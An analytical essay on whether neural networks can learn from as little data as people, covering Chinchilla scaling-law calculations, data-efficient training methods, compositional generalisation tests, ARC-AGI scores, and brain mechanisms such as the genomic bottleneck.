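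With present methods, neural networks therefore probably need at least tens of times as much data as people to gain broad understanding, even in a fair comparison. This doesn't limit what networks can learn where data is plentiful, because developers can supply more. It matters more where data is scarce. If doctors have recorded only two hundred cases of a disease, developers can't supply fifty times as many.

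## Whether larger networks would learn from as little data as people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers and rejects the proposal that people might learn from little data simply because their brains are so big, and that developers could therefore close the gap by building bigger networks. The proposal draws on the fact that larger networks usually need less data than smaller ones to reach the same score. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, while Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about twenty times the size of these models.

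The factor of twenty is crude, and it could be wrong in either direction. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that many people read the neuroscience as showing that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. But people can lose much of their brain early in life and still develop well, which suggests that much of its capacity is spare. Image networks also share weights across a picture, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Patel avoids this problem by asking how much data an infinitely large network would save.

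### The saving from infinite size

The answer comes from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla formula after a model they trained:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of new text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from limited size, and the third is that from limited data. Researchers find $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting the formula to many training runs.

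Training takes computing power roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A model is compute-optimal if it splits that power between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. At the best split, making the model 1 per cent bigger and the data 1 per cent smaller changes nothing, so the gain in one term equals the loss in the other:

$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the two add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large network has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data $D'$, for which

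$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the original values, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, the saving is $1.840^{3.51}$, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them poorly because its values had been rounded and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give $2.052^{2.73}$, or about 7.1. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to smaller models and different text. Their values, 0.283 and 0.435, also give about 8.5.

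A finite network could get much of this reduction in data. On the corrected fit, making a compute-optimal model twenty times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about 4. The larger model would be roughly the size of the brain, if synapses count as parameters.

These savings are small compared with the gap between people and models. In the fair comparison, models needed an estimated 50 to 50,000 times as much data as people to understand text as broadly as an adult. Dividing by 7 leaves a gap of about 7 to 7,000 times, so increasing size alone would close the gap only if the true gap is smaller than the lowest estimate.

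The factor of 7 does depend on the model being compute-optimal. Companies often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. In general the saving is

$$\left(1+\frac{\text{size term}}{\text{data term}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

On the corrected fit, limited size adds 5.6 times as much to the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens as limited data does. An infinitely large network could therefore reach the same loss with about 1/175 of the data, though much of that reduction comes from undoing the decision to keep the model small. It would still need 91 billion tokens, around 450 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for an eighteen-year-old.

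### How far the formula can be trusted

Patel points out that changing the constants would not change the nature of the result, but this is true only because the formula adds the size and data terms, so extra size can never remove the data term. If size also affects how much a network learns from each token, the formula may be wrong about very large networks. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula that links the two terms. In one set of runs, the linked formula's errors were about a third as large when predicting the results of bigger models, though the two formulas were nearly equally accurate on the predictions that extrapolated furthest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to divide computing power between size and data, but the formula could give good advice about ordinary models and still fail for extreme ones.

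Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on far more data per parameter than a person gets per synapse. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, while a person with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 200 million words has had two words for every million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for a few runs with very little data per parameter, the five worst of which had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those runs did worse than the formula predicts, which is some evidence against the idea that size alone makes a learner efficient.

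They also used ordinary training methods, which are designed for plentiful text that a model trains on about once. Someone with little text and a lot of computing power would train differently.

### Training with little text and a lot of computing power

With a fixed amount of text, ordinary training eventually gives worse results as networks grow. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second reading of the same text is nearly as useful as new text, but further readings are less useful. For 500 million tokens, they predict that a model with 164 million parameters that reads the text about five times would reach the lowest loss. Beyond that point, using more computing power to enlarge the model or repeat the text raises the loss.

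Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the same problem with 200 million tokens, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and retuned the number of passes through the data and the size of the training steps. With these changes, bigger models did better again. The two results are compatible because Chai and Xiong had used one training recipe throughout, and that recipe was what limited the useful size.

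Kim and colleagues further reduced the data needed by using ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Later work added synthetic text and hundreds of passes through the same data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another language model write explanations linking the parts of each document, and inserted these into the text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as many words as a twelve-year-old has encountered. They saved many versions of the model during training, trained each new version partly to match the one before, and combined the versions' predictions.

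| Source | Method | Data saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | One large model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Ordinary training at its best size and number of passes |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Five such models combined | 3.75 times | The same |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Infinitely many infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 5.17 times | The same |
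| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Documents extended with synthetic explanations | 1.80 times | Well-tuned training on the real text alone |
| Mandal and colleagues | Up to 960 passes, many saved versions combined | 12.9 times | A public reference recipe |

The last figure looks the best partly because its reference is weak. Mandal and colleagues also trained a plain ensemble of eight models for comparison, and it already needed only a tenth as much data as the same reference. The reduction in data from using synthetic text is also somewhat overstated, because the model that wrote the text had learned from a vast amount of other text. The largest reported reduction, 17.5 times, comes from giving an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies of the model trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent together, while one copy trained on 73 billion scored 39.2 per cent. But Kim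 and colleagues had tuned the settings for the small data set and used another team's settings for the large one.

Nobody knows whether such savings would carry over to leading models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings stay about the same as data grows. However, Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of repeating or paraphrasing text levelled off, and did so sooner for larger models. They predict that paraphrasing will not help models of 7 billion parameters or more, but their largest model had 600 million, so this also extrapolates far beyond what was tested.

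These methods also need less text because they train networks on the same text many times. In Mandal and colleagues' longest experiment, the networks together processed 96 billion tokens. A person reading 2,000 words an hour for sixteen hours a day would need more than 8,000 years to read that many words. Repetition is useful to a developer who has run out of text, but people evidently learn in some other way. They may replay memories, including during sleep, but hardly on that scale.

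### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern thinks size could matter much more if developers trained very large networks differently. The proposal builds on grokking, an effect that researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network soon memorises its training examples but gets nearly all new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get the new ones right too. The usual explanation is that the network first finds a solution that stores the answers, and that pressure towards smaller parameters eventually moves it to a general method, which is simpler and which many more parameter settings can carry out.

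Gwern suggests that human brains reach general solutions in roughly this way, and that today's language models mostly stop at the memorising stage. That would fit the fact that people remember little of what they read but often understand it well, while models can recite whole pages and still make silly mistakes. Gwern also mentions savants, some of whom can memorise entire books but struggle to explain a proverb.

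The recipe has three main parts:

- The network should be enormous, with more than 10 trillion parameters and perhaps more than 100 trillion. Gwern expects the extra parameters to open up smooth routes from the memorising solution to the general one.
- The text should be short, varied and carefully filtered, at around 100 million words, so that memorising it gains the network little.
- The learning rate (the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent) should repeatedly rise to a high value and fall again. Large steps knock, or "catapult", the network out of its current solution, and small steps let it settle into a better one.

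Gwern calls the proposal "speculative", and the case for it consists mostly of puzzles it would explain. One failed run would also be weak evidence against it, because Gwern expects the network to look bad until late in training and warns that early attempts may fail through bugs, poor settings or lack of time. The smaller tests in the essay are better. One is to train small networks on arithmetic and check whether catapulting makes their errors on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems fall faster as training grows. Another is to check whether catapulting makes a small image classifier resist adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make it misclassify them. Gwern says few other theories predict this.

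Mandal and colleagues have so far come closest to testing Gwern's idea, although they did not set out to do so. They used a rising and falling learning rate, strong weight decay, and a model that was large for the small amount of text it was trained on. Their loss improved gradually, and they report no sudden change from memorising to understanding. Very long runs produced worse individual models, and much of the benefit came from combining many versions. These results are mildly discouraging for Gwern's idea but don't refute it, because their model had 18 parameters per token, compared with at least 100,000 in Gwern's plan, and they did not measure performance on the hardest problems or resistance to adversarial examples.

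### What a different curve would mean

Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Taken literally, this is hard to establish, because nobody has measured a scaling curve for people. The Chinchilla formula predicts a model's error at guessing the next token, a task that even small, old language models do better than people. Patel's argument supports a narrower conclusion, that larger versions of present models would still need more data than people do to acquire the same abilities. This seems right if the formula holds anywhere near the sizes involved.

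One learner could need less data than another in two ways. Its error could fall with data at the same rate but from a lower starting point, so that it always needs the same fraction of the other's data. Or its error could fall faster, so that its advantage keeps growing. Gwern hopes for the second kind of improvement, but those that Kim and colleagues found in 2025 are of the first kind. Their fitted exponents for data were 0.23 to 0.24 for both ordinary and improved training. With exponents this small, a modest difference in error corresponds to a large difference in data. At 0.24, a method that cut the reducible part of the error (everything above $E$) by a factor of 2.6 would need only a fiftieth of the data to reach the same error.

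Either kind would show that people learn by a different method, which would support the claim that the brain has something present networks lack. But it would not show that networks can't use that method. A scaling curve describes one design trained in one way, and researchers have already got better curves by changing the weight decay or combining several models. The Chinchilla formula cannot show how far such changes could go, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to a single family of models, all trained in much the same way.

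## How far networks now generalise to unfamiliar tasks

Networks still need far more data than people do, but they now handle many unfamiliar cases that they failed on a few years ago. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly found tasks that were easy for people and nearly impossible for networks, and later networks have usually learned to do them. People who expect networks to reach a limit cite the remaining failures, while others cite how many earlier failures later networks have overcome.

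### Distorted pictures

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested people and three well-known image networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways. People recognised the objects better under nearly all of these distortions. Networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on it, but the improvement hardly carried over to the others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while white noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. Both look grainy to people, but networks trained on the first still did poorly on the second.

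The gap soon narrowed. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks, and the best of them beat people on most of the distortions, though people saw each picture only briefly. Many of the best networks had trained on far more pictures than earlier networks had. The networks still tended to make mistakes on different pictures than people did, which suggests that they recognise objects in a partly different way.

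According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), scientists had mostly tested whether a network's internal features can predict the activity of neurons in a primate's brain, which the features do fairly well. To look for differences between networks and brains, Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues at the university, in Toronto, also tested the reverse. They used 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears and chairs, and 300 drawings and other stylised versions. The neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' features. The team found no such mismatch when they compared one brain with another.

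The networks therefore seem to rely partly on features that the brain does not use. This mismatch is not evidence for the special-feature view, which requires the brain to have something that networks lack. The team also compared internal features rather than success on unfamiliar pictures, so a network could match the brain poorly and still generalise well. But the features that networks share with the brain better predicted people's behaviour, so the extra ones may partly explain the networks' unusual mistakes.

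### New combinations of familiar words

Fodor's argument about blue and red blocks, which Skalse cited, goes back to a 1988 paper by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains why the argument is a problem for networks in particular. A mind that stores a thought as a relation with slots can put the same items into the slots in any order. A network might instead store each arrangement as a whole, in which case being able to handle one arrangement doesn't guarantee that it can handle another.

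Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave as systematically as a person. They wanted to know why all human minds are systematic, and why anyone who can think of two blocks in one arrangement can also think of them in the other. A network could therefore generalise perfectly to new sentences without answering their question. Later researchers have mostly tested whether networks behave systematically, which is easier to measure.

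*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions. There are 20,910 possible commands. After training on a random 80 per cent of them, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. One network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of new ones right.

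The networks did far worse when the new commands differed systematically from those they were trained on. Lake and Baroni trained them on every command that needed up to 22 actions, then tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 per cent right. In another test, a network saw "jump" only by itself but saw other verbs in every combination, such as "run twice", and was then tested on commands such as "jump twice". An ordinary transformer later got 99.27 per cent of these wrong.

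Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reduced that error rate to 0.22 per cent. They used a standard transformer, with a small change to how it read long inputs, and trained it with a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The meanings of the words changed from one training exercise to the next, so the network could not memorise them and had to work them out from the examples in each exercise.

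Lake and Baroni also compared people with a network trained on 100,000 small sets of exercises, each with its own invented language. In one such language, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and "kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, then red. After 14 examples, 25 people interpreted 80.7 per cent of new phrases correctly and the network 82.4 per cent. Lake and Baroni had deliberately trained the network to make typical human mistakes, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. When they took the network's most likely answer each time, the best version got every phrase right.

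The new method did not help with longer commands in SCAN, where the error rate was still 100 per cent. But a language model had already solved that test without further training. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 16.7 per cent of the long commands right with an ordinary prompt, and 99.7 per cent when the prompt had it break each command into shorter ones first. People thought of breaking up the commands, so the model doesn't get all the credit, but the network could clearly do more than its score with the ordinary prompt suggested.

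### What the meta-learned network still gets wrong

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network performed poorly on rules only slightly different from those it was trained on, and was sometimes unsystematic even with familiar kinds of rule. Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that their method alone would not handle forms of generalisation the network had not been trained on.

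A result from November 2026 is harder to explain in that way. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) gave a network of the same kind examples of two rules, one that reversed the order of its parts and one that kept it. They then asked it to apply the reversing rule, the order-keeping rule and the reversing rule again in a chain. The network got none of these chains right, and mostly answered as if all three steps had used the reversing rule. When they asked about the two parts of the chain separately, it got both right 98.8 per cent of the time. The phrase lengths and rule forms were all within the range it had practised.

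This is good evidence that the network had not learned to apply rules in general. Willkomm and colleagues expect that practice on such chains would only add one more familiar pattern, and they suggest that large language models may have a similar problem that their huge training sets conceal. That is possible, but this network was tiny, with roughly 1.4 million parameters in Lake and Baroni's version, and nobody has tested people on the same chains. Lake and Baroni point out that people need practice too, since children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions and need years of education to learn to reason systematically in mathematics or programming.

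### Symbols inside trained networks

Skalse suspects that gradient descent seldom produces sentence-like representations. Tests of behaviour can't settle this, because it concerns a network's internal workings. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined those directly in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

A network represents everything as lists of numbers, and it's not obvious how such a list could record the order of things. Suppose the letters A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3. Adding the codes gives 4 for both "CA" and "AC". One solution is to multiply each letter's code by a code for its position. If the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), which is (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3). The general formula is

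$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the code for an item and $r_i$ is the code for its role, such as "first letter" or "subject of the sentence". The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one code by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, which is why the structure isn't visible in a network's raw numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal codes of many networks. They then replaced a network's own codes with the formula's and checked whether it still gave the right answers. Their most thorough test was of GPT-OSS, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. With the best choice of roles, replacing the codes lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

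They could also edit the model's internal code for its input. While the model was working out −2 + 3 × −4, which is −14, they subtracted the formula's code for a 3 in that position and added its code for an 8. The model then answered −34, the correct result with 8 in place of 3. In the code for a sentence, they could move "polite" from the object to the subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

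These results count against Skalse's suspicion, at least for short, artificial problems like these. The edits are the best evidence because they show that the model uses the structure and doesn't merely contain it. But McCoy and colleagues had to guess the roles in advance, and they do not explain how the networks produce such codes. They think the networks are only approximately symbolic, because some edits failed.

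A more serious limit is that the finding does not show how networks handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without, for instance, any examples of C in third place, and it could often still predict the network's code for such cases. But the network itself had trained on them. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often make mistakes when it is the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for combinations it has encountered. If so, it could have the right kind of representation and still fail to generalise, and the finding would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

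### Puzzles meant to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well people and machines handle new problems. Each task in the first two versions includes a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from task to task, so remembering old answers helps little.

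*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the first version's private test scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. Others may have failed, so a typical person might score below 100 per cent.

The third version uses small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and that people can solve all the games. The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions they need.

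The latest scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from ARC Prize's *Results*, are as high as or higher than most people's would be.

| Version | Task | Human result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Coloured grids | 97 and 98 per cent, from two people | 98.5 per cent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grids | At least two people solved every task | 95.8 per cent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | People can solve every game | 100 per cent |

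Progress on the games was sudden. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write between moves, and 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. GPT-6.2 apparently also kept its hidden reasoning when it scored 100 per cent. Allowing this seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move, but ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with notes alone.

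Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. In the more generous setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That median excludes people who failed to finish. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

Other models' scores suggest that skill with one kind of unfamiliar puzzle need not carry over to another, so too much should not be read into any one version of the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, are almost level on the harder grids, at 83.9 and 81.7 per cent, but ARC Prize lists them at 72.44 and 2.55 per cent on the games. Differences in the test arrangements may account for some of this gap. ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals,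 which real life often lacks.

### How much ARC depends on seeing

One objection to ARC is that it partly tests visual expectations. People see a connected patch of blue as an object, and they expect objects to move, fall or stop at walls. A language model often receives the same grid as rows of numbers. A person given rows of numbers would do worse too, even with the same ability to reason about new problems.

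Rearranging the cells of every grid in the same random way would preserve all the information in each task, so a learner without visual expectations would find the tasks no harder. People, however, would probably find most of them nearly impossible. In the video game study by Dubey and colleagues, a milder version of this experiment, people took more than ten times as long once familiar cues were gone.

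The early failures of language models on ARC may therefore have exaggerated how much worse than people they were at handling new problems. Their later successes are also weaker evidence of general ability than they appear, because companies can train models on the published tasks and similar ones, which may teach the models the same expectations that people bring to the tasks. A private ARC task would then test a model on a new rule within a familiar kind of problem.

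### Easy questions that models get wrong

On Humanity's First Exam, too, the best models make most of their mistakes in vision. Their individual answers were rarely wrong, but they did clearly worse when they had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. Extra reasoning does little to prevent these errors. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision.

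People had the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on pictures and their lowest on mathematics and reasoning. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy.

The exam cannot show that models are less reliable than people overall, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models and easy for people. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. They also removed questions that fewer than three out of four people answered correctly. People answered 80.3 per cent of the questions correctly before that step and 90.8 per cent of those in the final set. Someone could just as easily write an exam of questions that models always get right and people often get wrong.

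In about 8 per cent of their wrong answers, the models solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false assumption in the question. These errors are particularly relevant to generalisation because the models seem to have relied on memory instead of reading the question. People make such errors too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

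Failing one question also didn't mean that a model lacked the ability being tested. When one of the top twelve models had trouble with a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. About half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

### A proof at the research frontier

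The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge is at the other extreme. Kelly and colleagues also mention a computer-checkable version of the more general hypothesis, which includes the original as a special case. Nobody had a proof before, so no training text contained one, and the problem was a new case.

The model had surely read an enormous amount of mathematics, so the proof isn't evidence about how well it learns from little data. But reading alone doesn't explain the result, because mathematicians had access to the same literature and none of them found a proof in more than 160 years. A stronger reason for doubt is that a person took part, and the published result doesn't show how much of the success the model would have had alone.

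A model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount coffee mugs because success is judged differently in the two tasks. A proof has to work only once, and a computer can reject the failures. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, a single mistake in sixteen answers counts as failure. Frontier results therefore show how hard a problem a model can solve, but they are poor evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

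### Moving limits and persistent mistakes

The record so far counts against treating each failure as a sign of a permanent limit. Networks at first could not use "jump" in new commands, but later they could. They also could not play unfamiliar games, but within months they were playing them more efficiently than most people. Moving the supposed limit just beyond each new success adjusts the claim to fit the evidence, which Schindler's account of ad hoc hypotheses warns against.

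It is legitimate to make a harder test, or to report a failure and then try to fix it, as Lake and Baroni did. ARC Prize also said, before anyone had solved its games, that solving them would not prove general intelligence. But it is a mistake to conclude from a failure that networks can never succeed unless one has identified a cause of the failure that would persist.

Networks' mistakes on questions people find easy are better evidence that human generalisation depends on special features of the brain. If people and networks generalise differently, they should find different things hard, and they do. This supports the claim that they differ, but not that networks have a ceiling. For that, the mistakes would also have to stop becoming rarer as networks improve, and so far they are still becoming rarer. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 49.7 per cent on the strict version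 of Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent ten weeks later. OpenAI's best score rose from 83.4 to 92.4 per cent over about the same period. A few weeks is too short to rule out a plateau just above these scores.

The strongest pattern in favour of a lasting difference is that people did well on each version of ARC from the start, whereas networks needed new models. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the harder grids but only 7.78 per cent on the games. This pattern arises partly because researchers look for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so networks are almost bound to do badly at first. A fairer comparison would use new kinds of task chosen without checking how people or models performed on them.

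## Which learning mechanisms of the brain might matter, and whether networks can be given them

Engineers have built versions of several brain mechanisms into neural networks. The results bear on two of the four conditions for a special feature: that it improves generalisation and that nobody can add it to a network.

### Wiring written in the genome

Many animals can do things they have had almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) concludes from cases like these that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He also thinks animals learn quickly because useful wiring is in place at birth. Rat pups, for example, form a map of space the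 first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make such maps is innate, but each pup has to learn its own surroundings.

The genome is too small to list this wiring connection by connection. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, which is too high and seems to count a whole byte for each pair. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 10,000 gigabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. Even if the whole genome were used to store such parameters, it would hold only 375 million.

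Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a full list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least $10^{15}$ bits, over 150,000 times the genome's capacity. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* holds about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed to list the connections among its 302 neurons. Zador calls the limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck and suggests it may be useful, because short rules have to capture what matters in general and leave out accidental detail.

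Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea by giving every unit in a network a label. They trained a second, much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joins. For recognising handwritten digits, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated one with 600,000. The generated network classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network. For colour photographs, where the generated network had 92 times as many parameters as the small one, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

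The generated networks started out better but learned no faster than networks that had reached the same score by ordinary training. Their results on new tasks were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred networks from photographs to house numbers, generating just the first one or two layers helped more than copying them directly, but generating the last layers made learning worse. These results are good evidence that a compact code can hold a skill, but much weaker evidence that compression produces a better learner.

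Researchers can also give a program expectations by writing them in directly or by training it first on artificial data. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) wrote notions of objects, physics, agents and goals into a game-playing program, which then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need, though it was not a neural network. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a neural network, in this case a language model, on 160 million tokens of patterns produced by random rules on a grid. It then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a model that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text. This improvement is small compared with the gap between networks and people, which is at least tens of times.

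Zador's account also fits spiders better than programmers. He calls humans an outlier because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

### Whether the cortex runs a single algorithm

Byrnes's position depends on the cortex using much the same learning algorithm everywhere. The best-known evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, which operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The group reported in 2000 that cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. When the ferrets saw a light only through the rewired pathway, they reacted to it as a light and not as a sound. Something similar seems to happen in people who have been blind from an early age. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and they make more mistakes when researchers disrupt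 that activity.

But the rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than normal, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Seeing and hearing also both involve finding patterns in signals from a sheet of sensory cells, so the experiment doesn't show that the same tissue could learn grammar. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex probably combines many different elementary operations instead of repeating one. Zador points to patients who permanently have trouble with faces after losing a particular area of the cortex. If every area ran the same algorithm, one might expect another to take over, though areas may be too specialised by adulthood to do so.

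The cortex may well be uniform enough for Byrnes's purposes, but that would not distinguish brains from networks, because transformers also use one design for text, pictures and sound. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If mice have the same algorithm, it can't by itself explain why only people do mathematics, and the size of the human brain presumably matters too.

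### Rewards that evolution selected

Marblestone has suggested that the most important thing evolution produced was a set of good loss functions, which are measures of how badly a learner is doing. In people these would include pain, hunger, curiosity and a wish for approval. A short list of rewards would fit easily into the genome, and could still have a large effect on what a child learns. For example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer to look at faces when they first get the chance. This preference leads them to collect examples of something that will matter later, even though it contains no knowledge of any particular face.

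Changing what a network learns to predict can make its data more useful, as Aw and colleagues found with children's head-camera recordings. Curiosity has helped too. In some Atari games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things correctly before scoring, so a program that starts by acting at random learns almost nothing. DeepMind's Agent57 was therefore rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. In 2020 it became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test. Curiosity helped it find rewards it would otherwise have missed, but it still needed far more experience than people do. The hardest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play.

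Engineers can give a network any reward they can specify. A reward for curiosity is fairly easy to specify, but one for approval is much harder, since the program would have to recognise approval in faces and voices. No one has a complete list of human rewards, so most of Marblestone's proposal remains untested. Byrnes, who has written extensively about such rewards, doubts that they explain much of the gap.

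### How the brain might correct its errors

Gradient descent requires working out how much each parameter contributed to an error. Networks do this with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output. The brain probably does not do exactly this, because it would need feedback connections that match the strengths of the forward ones, and it would have to store its activity from the forward pass while it computed the errors. A synapse also seems to have access only to nearby information.

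Some neuroscientists still think the brain does something close to backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of cortical circuits that avoids many of the problems with this idea. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports evidence that individual neurons receive their own teaching signals on their dendrites, the branches that take in signals from other cells.

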